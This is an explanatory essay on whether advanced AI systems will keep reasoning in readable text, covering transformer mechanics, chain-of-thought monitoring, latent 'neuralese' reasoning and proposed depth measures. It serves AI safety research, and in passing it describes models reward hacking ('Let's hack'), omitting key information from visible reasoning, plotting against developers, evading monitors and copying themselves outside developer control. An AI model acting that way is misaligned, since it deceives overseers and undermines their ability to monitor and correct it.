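# Will the first transformative AI systems think and remember in readable text?

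## How do today's AI models think and remember?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. The leading AI chatbots, and the agents that write software or browse the web, are built around one. On a hard problem, a current model writes out intermediate steps in words, called the chain of thought, and reads them back before answering. Agents on long tasks also keep their notes in words. Both practices may be temporary, because engineers can also build models that carry reasoning from step to step in internal numbers that people cannot read. This is called latent reasoning, or "neuralese" when the chains are long. Nobody yet knows whether the first AI systems that sharply speed up AI research will reason in text or in these internal numbers.

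### One token through a transformer

Nearly all of these models use the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. As an example, we will follow the equals sign in the prompt "2 9 + 5 7 =", where each character is a token.

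The model first replaces the token with a list of numbers, called its embedding, from a table filled in during training. The 2017 model used 512 numbers per token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list can have tens of thousands of numbers in large models. At this stage, the list encodes little more than the fact that the token is an equals sign.

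The list then goes through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96, and modern frontier models have around 100, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Each layer has an attention part, which fetches information from earlier positions in the text, and a small neural network, which processes the result at each position separately. Both parts read the list and add their output to it, so the list is always the sum of the embedding and all the layers' outputs so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream, and treat it as the channel through which the layers pass information to each other.

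Attention works by matching. From the residual stream at each position, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them shorter lists of numbers. At position t it compares the query with the key of every position j up to t, turns the comparisons into weights α that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

o(t) = Σ α(t, j) · v(j), for j = 1 to t

In the example, the equals sign might put most of its weight on the 9 and the 7, the units digits. This brings their values to the equals sign, where the layer's neural network can combine them.

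After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities, which completes one forward pass. The software around the network then samples a token according to those probabilities, or takes the most likely one. If the token is an 8, the software adds it to the end of the text, and a new forward pass begins with the embedding of the 8 at the bottom layer.

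### What persists between tokens

The new pass would lose everything the previous pass computed at the equals sign if nothing stored it. The text persists, and so does the attention cache (or KV cache), which holds the keys and values of every earlier position at every layer. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes a routine in which a single forward pass over the whole prompt fills the cache, and each later token adds one entry.

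The cache saves the model from recomputing the same keys and values from the text at every step. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes this as trading memory for speed. If the cache is erased but the text is kept, a standard transformer will rebuild the cache.

Still, the cache holds far more numbers than the text has words, and it is natural to suspect that a model could carry on a long private train of thought in there. In a standard transformer it cannot, because information in the cache only travels upward. Attention at layer 41 reads what earlier positions held after layer 40. Whatever layer 60 worked out at the equals sign is available to layers 61 and above at later positions, and never to layer 10. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write down the two routes between positions.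 With h(i, ℓ) for the residual stream at position i after layer ℓ, and L for the number of layers, they are:

- Attention: h(i, ℓ) → h(j, ℓ+1), where j is the same position or a later one
- Token feedback: h(i, L) → probabilities → sampled token → h(i+1, 0)

Each step along the attention route moves up one layer, so a chain of dependent steps that runs through the cache alone can't have more steps than the model has layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so its limit is 96 steps, however long the text is. Extra positions let the model do more work in parallel, but they don't lengthen this chain.

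Information from a model's top layer can return to the bottom layer only through the sampled token. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. But the model can use all its layers again for each new token, so writing a thousand tokens allows GPT-3, which has 96 layers, a chain of up to 96,000 layers, provided the tokens carry what the next step needs. Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the longest run of such steps that passes through no readable text. In a standard transformer, that run is confined to a single forward pass.

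Because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones within a single pass, a model can fail on questions that need two lookups, the second of which depends on the first. It sometimes completes the first lookup so late that too few layers remain for the second. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Biran and colleagues fed that late result back into an earlier layer, which corrected up to 66% of the failures.

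### The same sum, with and without written steps

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) tested models on sums like the one above. To answer 29 + 57 directly, a model must write the 8 first. That 8 depends on the units column, because 9 + 7 makes 16, the 1 carries, and 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8. The model has to work all this out in one forward pass, before it has written anything. This is easy enough with two-digit numbers, but with eight-digit numbers a carry can pass through every column, so the leading digit of the answer may depend on all of them.

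In the other version, the model works column by column, as schoolchildren do. It writes a 6 and a carry of 1 for the units, then an 8 and a carry of 0 for the tens, and then the answer, 86. No forward pass has to handle more than one column, because the model writes each carry as a token that later passes can read.

Nye and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, also called weights) on 100,000 sums of one to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models that wrote out their steps could do the sums, but even the largest model that answered directly could not. On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the direct models failed completely, while larger models that wrote out their steps did better than smaller ones.

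Written steps did not always help. When the same team trained a much larger model on only 374 programming problems and had it predict what programs would output, it got 5% right with written steps and 10% without. The model did significantly better with written steps after the team added more training data, so a model apparently has to learn to write useful steps before they help.

### From prompting to reinforcement learning

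Models first learn to write out steps in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Developers run the network over an enormous body of human-made text and, at each position, compare the probabilities it gives for the next token with the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token, so it is about 0.1 if p was 90% and about 4.6 if p was 1%. An algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to more text. The trained network continues text roughly as people would, including text in which people puzzle over a problem, try something, and change their minds. Astral Codex Ten traces models' ability to use a chain of thought partly to such passages.

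At first, users had to prompt models to write out their reasoning steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by putting worked examples before the question. In one test problem, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. With a worked example to imitate, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Only models of around 100 billion parameters benefited, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps.

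In a control relevant to the argument about depth, Wei and colleagues also had the model write a row of dots instead of the steps. This gave it extra forward passes but no intermediate results to read back. The model did about as well as with no steps at all, so the gain evidently came from the tokens' content, not just from the extra computing time.

Prompting a model to reason step by step can work without examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" before the answer, which raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. The phrase brought no gain on commonsense questions, as one would expect if writing mainly helps where steps depend on one another.

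Prompting can only draw out the kind of reasoning steps a model has already learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the steps by their results. The model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) dates the company's first convincing results with this approach to mid-2023. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the first product, o1, in September 2024. On that year's AIME, an exam for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Scores for o1 rose with more RL and with more time spent on the chain of thought.

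OpenAI did not publish its recipe, but a Chinese company soon published one of its own. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a pretrained model and had it attempt each question 16 times. An attempt with reward r counted in training as

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If four of the 16 attempts are right and rewards depend only on correctness, each right attempt counts for about +1.7 and each wrong one for about −0.6. The actual rewards depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the required markers, but not on how the model reasoned or at what length. The model's AIME score still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run, and its chains of thought grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens.

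### Work that outlasts the context window

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. The large model that Nye and colleagues tested on programs in 2021 had a window of 1,024 tokens. Modern windows are far larger, but an agent (a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a browser or a code editor) can fill one on a long task. The model then writes a summary of the work so far, the software clears the window and the old cache, and the model builds a new cache from the summary's text and resumes work. An agent can also save notes to a file and open them later, or send messages that other agents take in as ordinary input. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) conclude in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that none of this lengthens the longest run of unreadable steps beyond one forward pass, because only text passes between windows or agents. This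 conclusion no longer holds if agents store or exchange internal numbers instead.

### Why the text matters

People and other models can read a model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, argues that a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks. It also argues that, by default, humans can understand this text.

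The first claim follows from the architecture described above. The second is weaker because it depends on pretraining, and the architecture doesn't require a token to mean what it means in English. During RL, DeepSeek's model began mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward for using one language consistently, which slightly reduced performance.

The text is also an incomplete record, because a model can do any reasoning that fits inside one forward pass without writing it down. It has still been useful for catching misbehaviour. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks often wrote that they were doing so, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack", and OpenAI caught a model misbehaving during training by monitoring its chain of thought (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Machines now do most of the reading, because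 thousands of agents can produce millions of pages. From o1 onward, OpenAI chose to show users a summary and keep the raw text to itself.

A residual stream can't be read like text. It is a list of thousands of numbers, and researchers are still in the early stages of learning to interpret such lists. Pachocki expects the AI systems of the next few years to increasingly drive their own development. If they do that work in text, their developers can at least read part of the reasoning behind each new system.

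## What would count as thinking primarily in text?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger turned this question into one that people could bet on: will the first transformative AI systems keep their intermediate thoughts and memories mainly in text? So that a bet could be settled, he used numbers to define which systems count as transformative and how much unreadable thinking "mainly" allows.

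### A thirtyfold speed-up

Roger defines early transformative AI as the first publicly announced AI system that makes progress in AI capabilities thirty times faster than it would be if staff at the major AI labs, and at the companies that make their hardware, had no AI tools better than those of 2020. In this hypothetical world, the labs may reorganise to get the most out of their people and money. For example, the real labs would meet the criterion if they took 10 days to produce stronger AI systems that the hypothetical labs would need 300 days to produce.

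Nobody can run this experiment, so the bet depends on Roger's own estimate of how it would come out. The baseline stays fixed at 2020, so a new model only has to make researchers thirty times faster than they would be with 2020's tools, not thirty times faster than they were with last year's model. A model that a lab kept secret would not settle the bet, even if it made researchers thirty times faster.

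Roger asked the same question about two weaker milestones that would probably come sooner. One was an AI system that reliably passes a two-hour Turing test against expert judges, and the other was one that solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

### Counting the steps between words

A system primarily uses text, in Roger's sense, if it meets two conditions:

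- Text bottlenecks: while the system produces an answer, no chain of more than 100,000 serial operations runs without its information passing through readable categories, most of which stand for words or pieces of words.
- Long thoughts: the system uses at least 1 million serial operations to produce the answer.

Roger counts only heavy operations, such as multiplying by a matrix. Each layer has two in its attention part and two in its small neural network. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it performs 384 of these operations in a forward pass, which Roger rounds to 400. Writing 1,000 tokens therefore takes 400,000 operations in sequence, which is too few for long thoughts, but writing 10,000 tokens takes 4 million, which is enough.

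GPT-3 meets the bottleneck condition easily. Its longest unreadable run is one forward pass of about 400 operations. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, points out that a model of GPT-3's depth would have to loop through all its layers 250 times before each token to reach Roger's limit.

The condition on long thoughts excludes systems that do their best work in snap judgements. An AI researcher that needed only a few hundred tokens per answer would have text bottlenecks, but it wouldn't do much of its thinking in text. So the bet can resolve "no" even if nobody builds a model that reasons in long chains of internal numbers.

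Roger compares these limits with the human brain. If a neuron takes about a millisecond to process a signal and fire, 100,000 firings in a row take 100 seconds, and a million take nearly 17 minutes. So a system could do the equivalent of more than a minute and a half of wordless human thought between words and still pass. The comparison is loose, since one matrix multiplication in a large model involves far more computation than one neuron firing.

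Roger's standard for the text is lenient. The words must make sense to at least some human speakers. They may carry a little extra information if people could take it in through something like a colour code. They don't have to be faithful, meaning that they need not give a true account of how the system reached its answer. Roger's limit covers the production of one answer, so it doesn't clearly apply to a system that saves unreadable memories during one answer and loads them for the next.

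### The Translucent Thoughts hypotheses

Roger's interest in the question came from a narrower set of claims about the first AI systems able to automate all cognitive tasks. Roger called them the Translucent Thoughts hypotheses, and gave all three together a probability of about 20% if such systems arrive before 2030:

1. These systems will have large language models at their core.
2. A language model can't find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass.
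3. Language models will solve complex tasks by writing in English, or in another language with plenty of human text to learn from.

If all three hypotheses hold, a system that plots against its developers has to plot partly in words. The third hypothesis doesn't guarantee that people could understand those words. Roger ruled out only a completely opaque scratchpad, and allowed that further training might fill the text with hidden information.

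The claim about single forward passes depends on model depth. Roger expected models before 2030 to have fewer than 2,000 layers, because deeper ones would cost too much to train, and doubted that 2,000 steps in a row were enough to work out such a plan. People need minutes to devise a complicated deception, which is time for over 100,000 neuron firings in a row. But Roger acknowledged that the brain may be inefficient, so that a trained network could plan in a few thousand steps, or that a system with an extraordinary talent for hacking might not need much of a plan.

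At four heavy operations per layer, 2,000 layers come to 8,000 operations. The forecasting question's limit is more than twelve times that number. A system could therefore count as primarily using text and still have far more room for wordless planning than Roger's own safety argument assumed, which is a good reason to want a lower limit.

### Stricter limits

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* keeps Roger's two conditions but cuts the limit on unreadable operations from 100,000 to 10,000. When the essay was written in 2025, reasoning models performed at most about 500 heavy operations per forward pass, and 100,000 already looked like a strong departure. Its example, the open model Qwen3-235B, has 94 layers, which makes 470 operations per pass if each layer counts as five (Roger counts four). At that rate, it would take about 21 passes in a row to reach the 10,000 limit and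 about 212 to reach Roger's.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who doubts that limits of this size mean much. Irving had been asking experts in circuit complexity, the mathematics of how many steps in a row a computation needs, and their shared view so far was that a bound on depth is only useful if it is very low. Irving considers a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound", and compares it to a company announcing that it monitors its models' reasoning but not giving the error rates. The essay takes these hundreds to be layers, since existing models already perform hundreds of operations per pass. On this reading, a few loops through the layers of a current model would make the bound worthless.

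A computation can do a lot in few steps by doing many things at once. A machine with enough processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Some problems are harder to speed up this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on planning a series of actions under uncertainty. If widely believed conjectures hold, no circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can solve this planning problem. That supports the idea that long plans need long chains of steps. But the result concerns how depth must grow with problem size, and it doesn't establish how many layers a particular model needs to plan.

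The Astra essay estimates that a model with twice GPT-4's depth could not work out a robust way around its monitors, but that one with ten or twenty times the depth might. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth. If it is around 500 heavy operations, the danger would begin somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000, which is close to the stricter limit and far below Roger's. This is one essayist's guess, but it suggests that 100,000 is too high for anyone concerned about safety.

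*What is neuralese?* defines neuralese only by whether a model feeds words or internal numbers back into itself, with no threshold. By this definition, feeding numbers back even once is a step into neuralese, however shallow the model.

An obvious weakness of this is that a 32-layer model run twice per token is as deep as a 64-layer model run once, and there is no clear reason why it would be harder to monitor. The Astra essay accepts that the two are equally worrying at equal depth. It still treats loops as the greater concern, because a deeper ordinary model needs more compute throughout training. A looped model might go from a few loops to many with little or no extra training. A ban on loops would prevent that, while a limit on depth only works if someone can check how deep the model is in use.

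### Measuring depth with circuits

Counting layers or heavy operations becomes awkward when architectures change, as the disagreement over four or five operations per layer shows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replace both counts with circuit depth. They break a network down into gates, each of which does one simple operation on at most two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to an output, and the depth of the network is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

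depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

Their example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies a simple function to the result (1 step). In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step). The output takes 1 step to multiply and 2 to add. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

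The circuits can't be unreasonably large. Otherwise a gigantic table with the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit, and every model would look shallow. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any circuit that computes the same outputs gives an upper limit on the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out such limits by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models. The limit was 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so it rose much more slowly than model size.

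For opaque serial depth, they apply this measure to the longest stretch between readable points. Let L be the number of layers, D the number of values in the residual stream at each position, and T the number of tokens. Up to a constant factor, the depth is then

- L · (log T + log D) for a standard transformer
- (L + T) · log D for a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next
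- L · N · (log T + log D) for a transformer that takes N latent steps

The transformer's depth barely changes when the text gets longer, but a latent chain of thought multiplies that depth by the number of steps. If a model can retrieve information from a memory that humans can't read, think further and write back to it, no formula in L, D and T limits the depth.

These figures depend on which points count as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave partly to judgement. They suggest testing whether people, or models standing in for them, can use the information at a point to answer questions about the system's reasoning. They also suggest looking at what training optimised that information for. If the model learned to produce it by imitating human writing, people can probably read it, although heavy training towards other goals weakens that argument.

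### Redwood's version

Sheffield and colleagues, at the research organisation Redwood Research, build on the argument from training. They wanted a measure that a developer could work out before training a model, from the architecture, the training recipe and the way the model will run. They call it NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth". An output counts as rooted in natural language under these rules:

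- The model first learned to produce such outputs by imitating material that people understand. This includes code, data files and images as well as prose.
- The outputs are still tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning, such as the end of a text.
- The developers haven't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, for instance as a code for its own internal numbers.

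They add that training must not send corrections backwards through the tokens as if these were adjustable numbers. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't do this.

A model that feeds itself a blend of several tokens breaks the rule on outputs, because it never saw blends in pretraining. A model with a private vocabulary of new tokens with no human meaning also breaks the rule, even though each token carries no more information than a word. Sheffield and colleagues considered a simpler rule that would only limit how many bits pass through each bottleneck. That rule would be easier to state formally but would allow private vocabularies.

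For a standard transformer with L layers, width d (the length of the residual stream) and a context of S tokens, the depth is roughly

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms come from adding in pairs. In each layer the model computes three sums over d numbers, one after another, and a fourth over the wider middle of its small neural network. That middle is usually four times as wide, which adds 2 steps. Comparing a query with a key means adding about 128 products, or 7 steps. Attention also adds up values from all S positions. The remaining 8 steps cover everything else, and 2 + 7 + 8 makes the 17.

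A model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a context of a million tokens has a depth of 9,300. The base-2 logarithm of the width is 14, and that of the context rounds up to 20, so each layer has a depth of 4 × 14 + 20 + 17 = 93. Doubling the width would add only 4 steps per layer, and doubling the context only 1, while doubling the number of layers would double the total. If the model took 1,000 latent steps before it wrote anything, its NLS depth would be 9.3 million.

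No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. A model with 1,000 latent steps would be far outside this range. Sheffield and colleagues don't set a limit, and the limits from the earlier definitions shouldn't be applied directly to NLS depth, because the measures count differently. The 100-layer model performs about 400 heavy operations per pass by Roger's count but has an NLS depth of 9,300. For this model, Roger's limit of 100,000 operations corresponds to an NLS depth of about 2.3 million, and the stricter limit of 10,000 corresponds to about 230,000.

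The measure has flaws, and its designers point out some of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, scores high relative to its number of layers because it runs long chains of operations that each take very little compute. Sheffield and colleagues regard that as a fault in their definition. Another Chinese model, Kimi-K3, also scores high, but they find the change in its architecture somewhat concerning.

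Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report this depth for all their general-purpose models near the frontier, including those they use only internally. A company could report it as a multiple of an open model's depth, and outsiders could check the figure by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture. Redwood concedes that depth can miss communication between agents. If agents exchange parts of their attention caches, they may share a lot of information in unreadable form while the depth hardly rises.

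### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies four of these standards to a model with 100 layers, 400 heavy operations per pass and an NLS depth of 9,300. It assumes that answers are long enough to meet Roger's condition on long thoughts, that each loop repeats the whole stack of layers, and that the model discards its internal state, except for the usual attention cache, when it writes a token.

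| Model | Limit of 100,000 operations | Limit of 10,000 operations | NLS depth | No loops in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled chain of thought | Text, if some people can make sense of it | Text | 9,300 | Text |
| 3 loops per token | Text (1,200 operations) | Text | 27,900 | Partly neuralese |
| 100 loops per token | Text (40,000 operations) | Neuralese | 930,000 | Partly neuralese |
| 1,000 latent steps | Neuralese (400,000 operations) | Neuralese | 9.3 million | Neuralese |

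Under all four standards, 1,000 latent steps would count as thinking outside text. The standards differ on loops, and 100 loops per token would pass Roger's test, though no model in use today comes near that depth. The result also depends on the assumption about the cache. Sheffield and colleagues note that in some looped designs, an early loop at one token can use the result of a late loop at the previous token. The depth then grows with every token, so even a small number of loops doesn't assure that the model thinks primarily in text.

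A garbled chain of thought is harder to classify. *13 Arguments* requires readable categories, but treats language that drifts away from English during reinforcement learning as a separate problem from neuralese. NLS depth is defined to ignore such drift, because nobody can predict before training how garbled a model's writing will become. Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' question test, a garbled chain could instead count as opaque. If readers can't use a garbled chain of 10,000 tokens to answer questions, none of its tokens is a readable point, and the opaque serial depth is that of 10,000 forward passes instead of one.

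### Text that passes the test and misleads

Suppose the 100-layer model writes 10,000 tokens deriving an answer step by step, but it actually took the answer from a hint in the prompt, which it could do in one forward pass. It has performed 4 million heavy operations, with no unreadable run longer than 400. This counts as text by every standard in the table, even though the written derivation is not how the model got the answer. Such a case is plausible. *What is neuralese?* cites a 2025 Anthropic paper that found models can leave key information out of their visible reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring the chain of thought lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed.

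Low depth still helps in such cases. In the blog version of the NLS proposal, Redwood Research argues that the most worrying things a model might do in secret, such as setting up a copy of itself that its developers don't control, probably take many steps that build on each other, so a shallow model would have to write some of them down. A model can take a hint from a prompt without such a chain of steps, so low depth does nothing to expose that.

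NLS depth can also stay low while the text gets harder to follow. A text diffusion model drafts a whole passage at once and revises it over many rounds. If only tokens pass from one round to the next, its NLS depth is that of a single round. But Redwood expects the drafts to be much less legible than an ordinary chain of thought, and considered a rule limiting models to writing a few tokens at a time.

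Redwood also considered requiring that a model behave the same after another program has reworded its reasoning. The rewording would remove anything without a clear meaning to people. For example, the program could swap a long number that didn't follow from anything earlier for a random one. If the model did just as well afterwards, it probably wasn't relying on meaning that people couldn't see. But a developer can run this check only on a finished model, and Redwood isn't sure that today's models would pass a demanding version of it.

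The most direct remedy would be to count a chain of thought as text only if it stays in legible, grammatical language. Redwood leans against this because it would give companies a reason to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which could make it a less honest record of the model's reasoning or make dishonesty harder to detect.

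## How much can a model do without writing its reasoning down?

A model that answers immediately has one forward pass to work with. How much it can do in that pass depends on the problem. Some problems split into parts that the model can work on in parallel, while others are chains in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

Repeated hashing is a good example of a chain. A hash function scrambles its input into a number of fixed length, and in practice the only way to find the output is to run the function. To hash something 1,000 times, you hash it, hash the result, and so on. Each step needs the result of the previous one, and nobody knows a shortcut, so a million computers would take as long as one.

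Suppose a model needs five layers to compute each hash in a chain. With 100 layers it can compute 20 hashes in a pass, and wider layers don't let it compute a 21st. If it writes each result down and reads it back, it can compute 1,000 hashes or a million. Looking for a name in a list of 10,000 is different, because the model can compare the name with every entry at once.

### What fixed depth rules out

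Computer scientists describe this limit with circuits. The circuits are built from AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Each gate may read any number of inputs. As the input length n grows, the number of gates may grow as n², n³ or any other fixed power of n, but the depth has to stay the same. The class of problems these circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

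*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 2023 proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer can't solve problems outside the class TC⁰ in one forward pass. The proof covers any transformer with a fixed number of layers whose internal numbers have about log n bits of precision, where n is the length of the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews the later work and finds that essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. The class includes nontrivial problems such as multiplying long numbers and sorting lists.

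Merrill and Sabharwal showed in a second paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), that the gain from written steps depends on how many the model may write. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), if that number can grow like a fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n, and they include most of what people use computers for.

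In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine moves a head along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token records one step of the machine. To take the next step, the transformer adds up all the earlier head movements to find where the head is, works out from the earlier tokens which symbol is on the tape there, and writes a new token. With no limit on the number of tokens, it can imitate any Turing machine.

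These theorems assume a gap between TC⁰ and P, which is unproven, though computer scientists widely believe it exists. A more important limitation here is that the theorems, like the 1987 result on planning, are about growing inputs, so we can't use them to tell whether a 100-layer model can do 20 reasoning steps or 2,000 without writing them down.

### Turning a solid with 60 orientations

He and colleagues measured the limit in small transformers by giving them a sequence of moves and asking for the final position. An easy version uses a clock hand with 60 positions. The order of the moves doesn't matter, so the model can add them up in parallel. A hard version has the same structure as rotating an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, which also has 60 orientations. Here the order matters, and a random guess is right 1.7% of the time.

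Models that wrote down the position after every move solved the hard version perfectly on sequences of up to 128 moves, the longest tested. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, no better than guessing. They also trained models to answer without any written steps, and gave them the correct running position at every move during training, so a lack of feedback can't explain the failures. These models kept track of about 8 moves with 2 layers, about 30 with 4 layers, and about 110 with 8 layers.

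Depth sets a hard limit on how many steps a model can do without writing them down, but in this range doubling the layers raised that limit almost fourfold. Extra layers would probably help less with repeated hashing. A model can combine rotations in pairs, as with sums, so 128 of them take only seven rounds, but nobody knows how to combine two hashes before the first has its input.

The same team tested finished reasoning models. After four rotations, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B named the right final orientation 62% of the time when it could write out its reasoning, and at most 3% of the time when it couldn't. On the 2024 AIME exam, replacing its chain of thought with filler lowered its accuracy by 82 percentage points. With only the first half of its chain, it got 33% of the problems right, and in 38% of cases that half already stated the answer. On the easier MATH-500 set, four open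 models scored between 13% and 33% without their chains. The largest model scored highest, but removing the chain lowered accuracy about as much for the large models as for the small ones.

He and colleagues also prove that no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a few tokens or a few latent steps. A developer who wants to do without text therefore has to supply the steps in another form.

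### Filler tokens

A model that can't write down its reasoning might still benefit from extra tokens with no content, such as a row of dots. The dots let the model do more computation in parallel but don't let it take more steps in sequence, so they should help with problems that split into independent parts and do little for problems that need a long chain of steps, each depending on the last.

The early results fit that account. The row of dots that Wei and colleagues tried in 2022 brought no gain. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on problems such as whether any three entries in a list sum to zero. A model can check all the triples at once, and with the right training the transformers learned to do this over a row of dots. But the skill was hard to teach. When the training data mixed dots with reasoning steps tailored to each problem,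 accuracy with dots stayed at the baseline for inputs of length 12 and 14.

Today's large models can use filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that frontier-scale models carry out several steps of reasoning over dots or counting sequences. The models' internal numbers at the filler positions contained the intermediate results, and the answers depended on them. An automatic method could recover those results without labelled examples, so someone with access to a model's internals may be able to read this kind of hidden reasoning.

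*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, performed when it had to answer immediately, with the numbers 1 to N added after each question as filler. On competition mathematics, its score rose from 77% with no filler to about 87% with 100 numbers and 90% with 500, and then stopped rising. On a hashing benchmark, 1,000 numbers raised its score only from 20% to 25%. On a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, ten numbers lowered its score by 14 points. Filler evidently helps on some tasks, but the plateau on mathematics is what one would expect if part of each problem is a chain of steps that must be done in order.

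### Measuring unwritten reasoning in human time

The theorems don't settle how much useful work a model can do in a forward pass. *Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) measured this for 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks that include mathematics, puzzles, programming and detecting sabotage. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning. Each question has an estimate of how long a person would need to answer it.

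From these data the team computes a no-CoT time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time without a chain of thought. The method corrects each score for lucky guesses and gives every benchmark the same weight. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here h is the horizon, the value of t at which p is one half, and a sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The method allows for uncertainty in the human times.

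GPT-5.5 had an estimated horizon of 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled about once a year. Extrapolating that trend back from GPT-5.5 gives GPT-2 a horizon of just over a second. Gould and colleagues' median forecast was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected horizons of about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

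They also estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers has twice the horizon. It makes sense that depth would help, given how much it helped the small transformers, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Deeper models usually have more parameters too, and they tend to be newer, with better training data. In a comparison across models, all of these improvements look like effects of depth. To isolate the effect of depth, someone would have to train models that differ only in their number of layers, on tasks as varied as these.

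### GPT-6 Astra

A newer model soon exceeded the forecast. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models. AISI measured a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 8.6 times as long, or slightly more than three years of progress at the old rate. AISI had little time for testing and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

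Members of the *Think Fast* team then ran Astra on 37 of their benchmarks. It did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, and the largest gains were on tasks that need several steps in a row:

| Benchmark, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
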